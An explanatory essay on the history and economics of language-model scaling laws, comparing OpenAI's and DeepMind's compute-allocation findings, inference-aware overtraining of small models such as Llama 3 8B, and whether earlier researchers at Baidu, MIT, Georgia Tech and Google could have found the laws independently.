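Databricks, a software company that also trains language models, produced a third set of runs. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on web text and code, using between about 10^18 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP. They were studying very long training runs rather than the allocation rule, but they fitted DeepMind's loss formula to the results. Their constants imply that the best model size grows as about C^0.57, or C^0.62 if the fit is limited to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. These figures are rough because the formula fitted the smallest model's long runs poorly.

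Videau's team at Meta also found exponents close to one half on runs other than DeepMind's. Liu and Gore fitted 323 runs that used up to 4 × 10^21 FLOP and estimated exponents of 0.52 for model size and 0.48 for tokens. Apart from the 0.62, all these estimates of the model-size exponent are within about 0.07 of one half, and all are well below OpenAI's 0.73.

Researchers are also applying DeepMind's methods to multimodal models, which process images as well as text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) estimates the allocation exponents twice, from IsoFLOP curves and from the envelope of the training curves. It measures how to split compute between model size and data for multimodal training instead of assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

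### Whether better text favours larger models

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek have suggested that a developer with cleaner text should put more of its compute into model size. In DeepMind's formula, this would follow if cleaner text lowered the constant B, so that the same number of tokens left a smaller penalty. The best use of a given amount of compute would then be a larger model trained on fewer tokens. With the corrected constants, a 10 percent fall in B makes the best model 16 percent larger for the same compute and lowers the best number of tokens per parameter by about a quarter.

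Better text could also raise β, the rate at which the penalty for limited text shrinks. The best model size would then grow faster with compute, because its exponent is β/(α + β).

Results from different laboratories show no clear pattern. DeepMind and Porian's team each found exponents for model size of about 0.5 on several collections of text. Meta filtered its web pages heavily, partly with classifiers trained on an earlier Llama model's judgements of quality, and found a lower exponent of 0.47. If DeepSeek's suggestion were right, Meta's exponent should have been higher. But Meta's tokenizer, model design and training settings also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the text.

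The same number of tokens can also represent different amounts of text, depending on the tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Fifteen trillion Llama 3 tokens therefore hold about as much English text as 19 trillion Llama 2 tokens.

The order of the training data can also matter. In one experiment, Meta ended the training of its 8-billion-parameter model with problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. This raised the model's scores on held-out problems by 24.0 and 6.4 percent, respectively. Doing the same with the 405-billion-parameter model made almost no difference.

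### Counting the cost of running a model

Following DeepMind's law minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but a company that offers a model to the public also pays each time someone uses it. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on the first Llama models, argued that for a given level of performance the best model is "not the fastest to train but the fastest at inference", meaning the fastest to run once trained. A smaller model trained for longer costs more to train but less to run, so it can be cheaper overall. Meta found that a model with 7 billion parameters was still improving after a trillion tokens, or 143 per parameter.

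Sardana and colleagues turned this argument into a calculation. They added the compute for running the model, about 2N operations per token, to the 6ND for training:

C_total = 6ND + 2ND_inf

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process in use, counting both what users enter and what it generates. DeepMind had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute. The problem has no general algebraic solution, so they solved it numerically, using DeepMind's original constants.

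In their main example, a developer wants a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. The table compares the 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter model trained long enough to reach the same predicted loss.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
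| Tokens per parameter | 44 | 177 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^22 |
| Compute to process 2 trillion tokens (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^22 |

The smaller model takes 16 percent more compute to train but uses 17 percent less in total. Its savings during use offset the extra training compute after about 590 billion tokens. If the developer expects less use than that, the larger model uses less compute overall.

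The original constants understate the benefit of choosing the smaller model. With the corrected ones, the 13-billion-parameter model needs only 260 billion training tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 580 billion to match it. Running the model then accounts for a larger share of total compute, and choosing the smaller one saves 28 percent of that total.

The case for small models is even stronger when cost is measured in dollars. Chips can process the tokens in a prompt together, but they generate a reply one token at a time, which leaves most of their capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips achieve 50 percent of their maximum speed in training and 1 percent when generating text. They also assumed that a typical request has 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens.

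Under those assumptions, consider a developer that wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects 17.5 billion requests, or about 5 trillion tokens. To minimise compute, it would train a 16.4-billion-parameter model on 199 tokens per parameter. To minimise dollar cost, it would train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 12.1 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 per parameter, which would cut the total cost by 58 percent.

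### Whether small models keep improving

These savings are possible only if a small model can keep improving for that long. An earlier analysis had proposed a critical size, about 30 percent of the compute-optimal one, below which a model could not match the compute-optimal model however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training a 150-million-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and some larger models on up to 1,000. Loss and the number of mistakes on a collection of test tasks were both still falling when training ended. They found no sign of a critical size, though they did not test the larger models at the most extreme ratios.

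However, when Sardana and colleagues fitted DeepMind's formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much small models would improve with further training at high ratios. Their cost calculations also extrapolate the formula to high ratios, so the real savings are probably smaller than they calculated.

Sardana's method also requires a developer to estimate a model's lifetime use before training it. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) consider the method impractical for this reason, but even a rough forecast can tell a developer whether a model is for a few researchers or for millions of customers. They add that parameter count is an incomplete guide to running costs, because models of the same size can differ by a factor of 3.5 in how long they take to respond. They propose choosing the model's shape together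 with its size and training text.

### From LLaMA to Llama 3

The table shows how far practice has moved from 20 tokens per parameter. The figures for the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters come from Sardana and colleagues, except for OLMo, an openly documented research model. The figures for OLMo and Llama 3 70B come from Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, and the figure for LLaMA 65B comes from *From Words to Watts* (2023).

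| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 2 trillion | 286 |
| OLMo-7B (2024) | 2.46 trillion | 351 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

Among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ratio of training tokens to parameters rose thirteenfold in little more than a year. Meta's largest models stayed much closer to DeepMind's ratio, with 22 tokens per parameter in 2023 and 39 in 2024. Meta trained all the Llama 3 models on about the same amount of text, so the smallest has by far the highest ratio.

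The smallest GPT-3 model had an even higher ratio of training tokens to parameters, but OpenAI trained it mainly to study the effect of size. Meta trained its small models well past the compute-optimal point so that they would perform better at a given running cost.

Other groups did the same on smaller budgets. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) reports training a model of about 3 billion parameters on 627 billion tokens, nearly 12 times the 54 billion that DeepMind's rule would give it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *TinyLlama*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model for up to three passes through about a trillion tokens, or as many as 2,700 tokens per parameter, though most were repeats. Bordt and colleagues (2025) write that almost all recent models with 7 billion parameters had trained on far more text than DeepMind's rule suggests. They measure training in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount,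 and OLMo-7B trained on 17.5 times that amount.

DeepMind's formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra training compute Meta used to keep Llama 3 8B small. Training it took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than training Chinchilla. With the corrected constants, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens would reach the same predicted loss with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so Meta used 5.5 times as much training compute as the larger model would have needed. In return, the 8-billion-parameter model takes less than a quarter as much compute to run as the larger one would.

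By that estimate, Llama 3 8B saves compute overall only after processing about 11 trillion tokens, which would take three years at 10 billion tokens a day. The true figure is probably higher, because the formula tends to overestimate the benefit of such long training. The model would pay for itself in dollars much sooner. It also needs less memory, so people can run it on cheaper hardware.

A small model's training compute can also be hard to separate from that of larger models in the same family. Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models after their main training, so some of their quality came from compute that a tokens-per-parameter figure does not include.

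Longer training can also reduce how much leaked test questions inflate a model's scores, which was one of the doubts about Chinchilla. Bordt and colleagues deliberately added test questions to the training text. A 774-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter scored 15 percentage points higher on questions that appeared four times than on new ones. When they trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, even 12 repetitions made no detectable difference. Larger models remember more, which explains part of the contrast, but the effect also shrank when they trained the same small model for longer.

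### Mixture-of-experts models

The ratio has a clear meaning for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network chooses a few of them for each token. This adds capacity without a proportional rise in compute, as Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026).

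A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts: its total parameters and the active parameters that each token uses. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion total parameters and 20 billion active ones on 12 trillion tokens. That is 30 tokens per total parameter and 600 per active parameter. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so it is 6 × 20 billion × 12 trillion, or 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP. With that compute, DeepMind's rule would give a dense model of about 110 billion parameters trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens.

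Neither ratio can be compared directly with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. In DeepMind's formula, the parameter count N represents both how much a model can learn and how much compute each token takes. These differ in a mixture-of-experts model, because inactive experts increase how much the model can learn but add very little compute per token. The best number of training tokens may therefore depend on how many experts there are and how many each token uses, which experiments on dense models cannot measure.

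One solution is to replace the parameter count with the compute used per token, M, so that C = MD. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), another multimodal study, does this and varies M at each budget to draw IsoFLOP curves. Models with different designs can then be compared by the compute they use per token. M alone does not determine how many inactive parameters to add, which also matters to developers because every expert takes up memory, even when a given token does not use it.

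Meta made Llama 3 a dense model, mainly because it expected training to be more stable. This complication therefore doesn't affect the ratios in the table above.

### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not publish parameter or token counts for their leading models, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratios of tokens to parameters. An estimate of the training compute would not be enough, because the same compute can train models with very different ratios. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used could have trained a dense model of 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens or one of 100 billion on 63 trillion.

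Prices and response times give only weak clues about a model's size. A fast, cheap model probably has few active parameters, but it might also run on better hardware or be sold at a loss. Companies with many paying users have at least as much reason as Meta to train small models for a long time, so they probably do, but the published evidence for overtraining comes from models whose developers disclosed the figures.

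### What "undertrained" means now

Developers still use DeepMind's law to choose the size of a flagship model and to describe how far beyond the compute-optimal amount of data they have trained a smaller one. For models that many people will use, developers now more often use the law for comparison than to set model size and training data.

Llama 3 405B is a better comparison than Llama 3 8B for judging how undertrained the models of 2020 to 2022 were, because Meta chose the 405B model's size to be roughly compute-optimal. It was trained on about 23 times as many tokens per parameter as GPT-3, which had 1.7. Llama 3 8B had about 1,900, a ratio Meta chose to save on running costs. Reaching that ratio with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have taken about 330 trillion tokens.

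Hoffmann and colleagues judged the earlier models by training compute alone. The cost of running a model is another reason to prefer a smaller one, so including it strengthens their criticism.

A compute-optimal model can also be too large, however, if the aim is to minimize total compute for training and use. Sardana and colleagues considered a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. A 41.6-billion-parameter model trained on 7.9 trillion tokens would provide that quality with 12 percent less total compute. Whether a model counts as undertrained therefore depends on whether the developer wanted to save compute during training or over the model's lifetime.

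## Whether others could have found the laws without OpenAI

Work from before January 2020 is better evidence of what researchers could have done without OpenAI's paper than the many scaling studies run now, which can all copy the methods that OpenAI and DeepMind published. By January 2020, groups at Baidu, MIT, Google and Georgia Tech had published relevant results. The Georgia Tech paper had proposed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion.

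### Baidu's learning curves

The Chinese internet company Baidu ran the broadest of these early studies. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how fast error falls as training data grows. They covered machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and used about 50 years of GPU time. (GPUs are the chips on which most developers train neural networks.)

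The team cut each training set into samples, each about twice as large as the last. For each sample, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on held-out data. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. For models that predict the next word, the loss fell as about D^−0.066, where D is the number of words. A better network design lowered the whole curve but hardly changed its slope.

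The best model size also followed a power law. For most of the word models, it grew as about D^0.69, where D is the amount of text, so 100 times as much text called for a model about 24 times larger. Equivalently, text has to grow as about N^1.45, where N is the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues described this result as the opposite of their own.

The two groups measured only partly the same thing. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its rule for avoiding overfitting, because that rule also concerns the amount of distinct text a model needs. It says that text should grow as N^0.74, where N is the model's size, so 100 times as much text would support a model about 500 times larger. Some of the gap may exist because Baidu's big models were hard to train well and sometimes did not fit in a GPU's memory. Both problems would have made the best model size look too small at the top of the range.

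Baidu's researchers looked for the model that did best on each sample of data, however much compute it took to train, rather than the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute. If every model had made the same number of passes through its data, compute (C) would have grown in proportion to model size times the amount of text, and their result would imply that model size grows as C^0.41 and text as C^0.59. Those exponents are closer to DeepMind's than to OpenAI's, but this is probably luck, since the researchers didn't penalize models for using more compute.

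Two years later, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used the same curves to forecast what future systems would need. They chose a target accuracy for each task, then calculated the data and model size needed to reach it, and then the compute. They estimated that word prediction would need 77 billion words and a model with 24 billion parameters. One pass through that much text would have taken a single chip about 84 years. With 2,048 chips and a network design that needed less compute, they thought it could take about a week.

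Compute was again a result of the calculation, not a limit on it, so the forecast never had to trade model size against data. But the forecast does show that people outside OpenAI were already thinking about very large language models. For models that predict single characters, the Baidu team projected 146 billion parameters, not far below GPT-3's 175 billion. They also cited a paper by Google researchers who wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words.

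### A formula for size and data together

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) varied model size and the amount of data together. The team, based mostly at MIT, used six image datasets and three text datasets, and trained models at 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size on each. The experiments were small, with at most 41 million parameters in a language model and 100 million words in a text dataset.

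The MIT team's formula adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data to a constant, the form that DeepMind's team fitted two and a half years later. (The MIT formula also has an adjustment for models that do little better than guessing.) Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that its predictions are similar to theirs, although their formula combines the two penalties differently.

The formula also extrapolated well. In one test, the team fitted it only to image models of at most a sixteenth of the full size, trained on at most an eighth of the data. Its predictions for the larger runs were off by 4.5 percent on average. In a similar test on text, the average error was 0.5 percent.

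Near the end of the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues took up the fixed-compute question. They noted that training compute is proportional to N × D if the number of passes through the data stays the same, and they solved for the model and data sizes that reach a given error with the least compute. The result is the balance condition that DeepMind's formula also gives, and one more line of algebra would have yielded the growth exponent for model size. The MIT team presented the condition as an example of what one could do with such a formula, and did not report the exponent or train models to test it.

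If they had gone on to measure the exponent, they could easily have got it wrong. They left word embeddings out of their parameter counts for language models, as OpenAI did, and they used the same training settings for models of every size. The later reproductions of OpenAI's study showed that both practices can push the exponent too high in small models.

### Equal growth in June 2019

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019), which came out seven months before OpenAI's paper, was mainly about the fixed-compute question. Komatsuzaki argued that developers were wasting compute by training on the same text repeatedly. By his count, Google's BERT had made 40 passes through its text and OpenAI's GPT-2 at least 20. He proposed that developers collect more text, go through it once, and then adjust the model's size while keeping parameters × tokens constant. He also noted that Baidu's 2017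 study had not examined this trade-off.

Komatsuzaki, who was at Georgia Tech's School of Mathematics, trained transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters. He plotted their losses against compute and noted where each one was the best of the three:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter at which this size was best |
|---|---|
| 18 million | up to 11.5 |
| 45 million | 1.8 to 12.9 |
| 128 million | 1.5 and above |

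All three ranges include ratios from 1.8 to 11.5. Komatsuzaki chose 5 tokens per parameter, near the middle of this overlap, as the target for a model of any size. A constant ratio implies that model size and training data grow in equal proportion, as in DeepMind's law. Komatsuzaki himself wrote that the best model size rises in proportion to the number of training steps, and that the compute required therefore rises with the square of the model size.

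His evidence for equal growth was weak. His three overlapping ranges fit a constant ratio, but they also fit one that slowly rises or falls, so he mostly assumed equal growth rather than measuring it. The range is so wide that GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 falls just outside it. Like OpenAI, he took his losses from partway through longer runs. His largest run used about 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP, and GPT-3 used roughly 900,000 times as much.

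Even so, his ratio would have worked better for OpenAI than its own law did. With GPT-3's compute, 5 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 102 billion parameters trained on 510 billion tokens, almost exactly the amount of text in OpenAI's training mix. According to the corrected version of DeepMind's loss formula, that model would have wasted about 14 percent of its compute, compared with 39 percent for GPT-3.

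Google researchers raised the same question in October 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, which introduced the T5 models, has a section built around the prompt "You were just given 4× more compute. How should you use it?" Starting from a model with 220 million parameters, the team compared training a bigger model, training for longer and combining several separately trained models. They offered practical advice for a fourfold increase in compute and did not attempt to find a law that would hold over many orders of magnitude.

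The table sets these studies beside OpenAI's.

| Study | Model sizes | Did it ask how to split fixed compute? | How model size and data should grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017 | up to 193 million parameters (speech) | No | Data faster |
| Georgia Tech, June 2019 | 18 to 128 million | Yes | Equally |
| MIT and others, September 2019 | up to 41 million (text) | Yes, in algebra only | Not stated |
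| Google, October 2019 | 220 million to start with | Yes, for one fourfold increase | Not stated |
| OpenAI, January 2020 | up to 1.5 billion | Yes | Model size faster |

By the end of 2019, researchers elsewhere had published the power laws, a good formula for size and data, the condition for the best split and a rough version of the right answer. None of them had measured how the best model size changes over a wide range of compute. OpenAI's main addition was this measurement, which it got wrong.

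### DeepMind's 26 months

DeepMind published its correction 26 months after OpenAI's paper. None of OpenAI's ten authors is among the 22 who wrote the Chinchilla paper, so DeepMind did not need to hire the people who did the original work. It already had the computers, text and training software it had used for Gopher.

DeepMind also didn't need OpenAI's measurements. A team that had never heard of OpenAI's exponent could have drawn the same IsoFLOP curves. Porian's team later found that Hoffmann and colleagues were mostly wrong about why OpenAI's exponent was too high, but their own result was still right because it came from a better experiment and didn't depend on that explanation.

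But DeepMind's researchers had also been working within OpenAI's framework until shortly before the Chinchilla paper came out in March 2022. In February, Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind published *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, which extends OpenAI's law for model size to mixture-of-experts models. Clark's team had several trillion tokens of text and saw no overfitting, so they treated the text as practically infinite and built on OpenAI's finding that loss at convergence is a power law in the number of parameters.

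They also trained on a fixed number of tokens, as OpenAI had in most of its runs, so their experiments showed little about the effect of more text. Eighteen of the 22 Chinchilla authors also co-wrote this paper, which suggests that good researchers with ample resources could keep using a fixed token count for a long time without seeing it as a problem. The short gap between the papers does not mean that the team suddenly changed its mind, because the two sets of experiments probably overlapped.

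It is unclear how much GPT-3 contributed to DeepMind's interest in large language models. Gopher's token count suggests that OpenAI influenced at least how DeepMind trained it. DeepMind might have built a very large language model anyway. Once it had one, it had a practical reason to study efficiency, and the appendices of *Scaling Language Models*, the Gopher paper, discuss at length how to train and run such models with less compute.

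The 26 months between OpenAI's paper and DeepMind's correction are a poor measure of how hard the problem was. By the corrected loss formula, training GPT-3 wasted enough compute for about 800 of the fixed-schedule experiments that Porian's team later ran, but few developers had a reason to run even one.

Some developers may also have known the corrected scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Companies do not have to disclose such findings, and they have reason to keep a better way of allocating training compute secret. The time between the two papers is therefore only an upper limit on how long the error lasted inside the leading laboratories.

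### Researchers who changed laboratories

Researchers also carried ideas about scaling between companies, and several of them had worked on speech recognition at Baidu. Dario Amodei was the first author of a 2016 paper on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser. According to Hestness and colleagues, that paper showed that the error rate of a 68-million-parameter model fell as a power of the amount of training data. Gregory Diamos co-wrote both that paper and Baidu's 2017 scaling study.

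Amodei later joined OpenAI, where he guided the 2020 scaling project. Rewon Child, who helped write its transformer code, had co-written a speech-recognition paper with members of the Deep Speech team. Heewoo Jun co-wrote the 2017 study at Baidu and, by October 2020, had co-written OpenAI's follow-up on images, video and mathematics.

DeepMind had its own connection to Baidu through Erich Elsen, who co-wrote the first Deep Speech paper in 2014 and both DeepMind scaling papers in 2022. So at least one member of the Chinchilla team had worked in a group with an early interest in training with more data, and he had not learned of the idea from OpenAI's 2020 paper.

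Author lists can show who worked together, but not who suggested what. Elsen is nineteenth of the 22 Chinchilla authors, and nothing in the list indicates that he brought the idea of a scaling study with him. The Baidu connection matters more for OpenAI. Amodei helped direct OpenAI's study and had seen a power law in his own earlier results, so the paper partly continued work begun elsewhere.

After January 2020, it is much harder to tell who was working independently. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), a theoretical paper, thanks Jonathan Rosenfeld for useful conversations, along with Tom Henighan and Sam McCandlish from the OpenAI study. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) continued the MIT research and noted that theorists had since taken up the subject. By then, researchers in all these groups could read one another's work and talk to one another, so a later discovery by any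 of them is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI.

### Who had the ability

The answer depends on which part of OpenAI's work we imagine removing. If OpenAI had trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 but never published its scaling paper, almost everything in the table above would still have existed, since it was published before that paper came out in January 2020. DeepMind would also have had the same computers and the same reasons to use them well.

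If OpenAI had never existed, Komatsuzaki might not have written his paper, or not in 2019, because his leading examples of wasteful training included OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2. The other precursors would more likely have appeared anyway. Baidu's study came out in 2017, before the first GPT model, and Rosenfeld and colleagues cited neither GPT nor GPT-2. These two studies are good evidence that researchers would have known about smooth power laws in model size and data without OpenAI.

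DeepMind's result shows that at least one other laboratory could measure the allocation exponent correctly. It is less clear how many others could have, since BigScience's own fit was very close to OpenAI's incorrect value. BigScience's researchers had read OpenAI's paper, which may have influenced their methods, but the errors that raised OpenAI's exponent are easy to make independently.

Porian's team found the correct scaling law with models smaller than the largest in OpenAI's study, so a careful group could have found it in 2019. A less careful group would probably have published a law similar to OpenAI's, and the large models of the next two years might have been much the same.

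### Who had a reason to pay

The strongest argument for OpenAI's importance concerns motive. Komatsuzaki put the cost of training the best generative models of 2019 at tens of thousands of dollars. Even if a bad split of compute between model size and data wasted a third of that, the loss would have been smaller than the cost of a thorough scaling study. Such a study makes financial sense only for a developer about to spend far more on one model than on all the experiments before it.

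In early 2020, OpenAI was one of the few laboratories in that position. GPT-3's unexpected success then gave OpenAI's competitors a reason to follow. A laboratory that considered very large language models a poor investment would have had no use for an exponent to calculate how large to make them. DeepMind was known for other kinds of research, such as systems that learn to play games. Without GPT-3's success, it might have kept using its compute for that research for some years longer.

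However, other developers also had a motive to study scaling. Language models were growing rapidly before GPT-3, and Google's T5 team, which built the largest one of 2019, was already asking how best to use extra compute. Baidu's forecasts and Google's hopes for a trillion-parameter model are further evidence of this motive. At that rate of growth, some developer would soon have faced a training bill large enough to make a scaling study worthwhile, even if nobody had trained GPT-3.

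The people who control the budget also have to believe a law before they will use it. Komatsuzaki published a better ratio than OpenAI's before OpenAI had published anything on the subject, yet all nine of the large models from 2020 to 2022 discussed above had fewer than 5 tokens per parameter. Perhaps their developers never saw his paper. If they did, his three small models were weak evidence for a decision worth millions of dollars. One of DeepMind's runs at its largest IsoFLOP budget used nearly 9,000 times as much compute as his largest run, and the company then trained Chinchilla to show that its law was right.

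The precursors show that university researchers could find the pattern and even guess the rule, but it probably took a company with a great deal of compute to establish the rule firmly enough for others to act on it. Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta could all have established it.

### How long it might have taken

Papers from Georgia Tech, MIT and Google all touched on the fixed-compute question between June and October 2019. When several groups get that close to a result within five months, the result rarely depends on any one of them. If OpenAI had kept its paper private, another group would probably have published a law for allocating compute within a year or two.

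The estimate is less certain for a world without GPT-3. The work at MIT and Georgia Tech would have remained small, and finding the laws would have depended on when a large company decided to spend heavily on language models. Google is the most likely candidate, given its plans in 2019, but it might have waited several more years. It might also have started soon without disclosing how it chose its model sizes.

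It is unclear whether OpenAI sped up or delayed the discovery of the equal-growth law. Its paper drew attention to the question of how to scale model size and data, and GPT-3 made the answer valuable. But the paper also confidently gave an answer that fitted its data almost perfectly, and for two years most developers either accepted that answer or copied GPT-3, which OpenAI had built using it. If nobody had published an exponent in 2020, the developers of Gopher or MT-NLG would have had more reason to measure one themselves, and might have reached DeepMind's result sooner.

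Researchers outside OpenAI could probably have worked out the laws on their own. They had most of what they needed before 2020, and at least one laboratory could put it together correctly. They might have lacked a reason to do the expensive part of the work for a while, and OpenAI's GPT-3 did more to provide that reason than its scaling paper did.

### The authors who later founded Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, four of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper, co-founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, Brown helped develop the transformer code and Amodei provided guidance throughout. Kaplan also held a post at Johns Hopkins University at the time.

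Four of Anthropic's founders co-wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the first paper to measure how the best model size changes over many orders of magnitude of compute. All four also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which had a greater effect on what other companies did. This record supports part of the claim, which people sometimes make, that Anthropic's founders discovered scaling and so bear a large share of the credit or blame for the growth of AI since 2020.

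But the discovery may not have depended on the people who led it. Baidu had published smooth power laws more than two years before the 2020 paper, and the MIT group had a formula closer to the one DeepMind later used. If another group would have published a compute law within a year or two, the founders' influence through the 2020 paper was mainly to bring it forward by that much. Their influence through GPT-3 may have been larger, because it is harder to name another company that was ready to train such a model in 2020. Training GPT-3 depended on OpenAI's money and computers as well as its researchers.

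The group that showed how predictably loss falls with compute also made the paper's mistake, recommending the allocation that made GPT-3 too large for its training text. The four had left OpenAI more than a year before DeepMind published the correction. Their departure may have made OpenAI less likely to find the error itself, but neither company has published what it knew in 2021, so we cannot rule out that they found it first.
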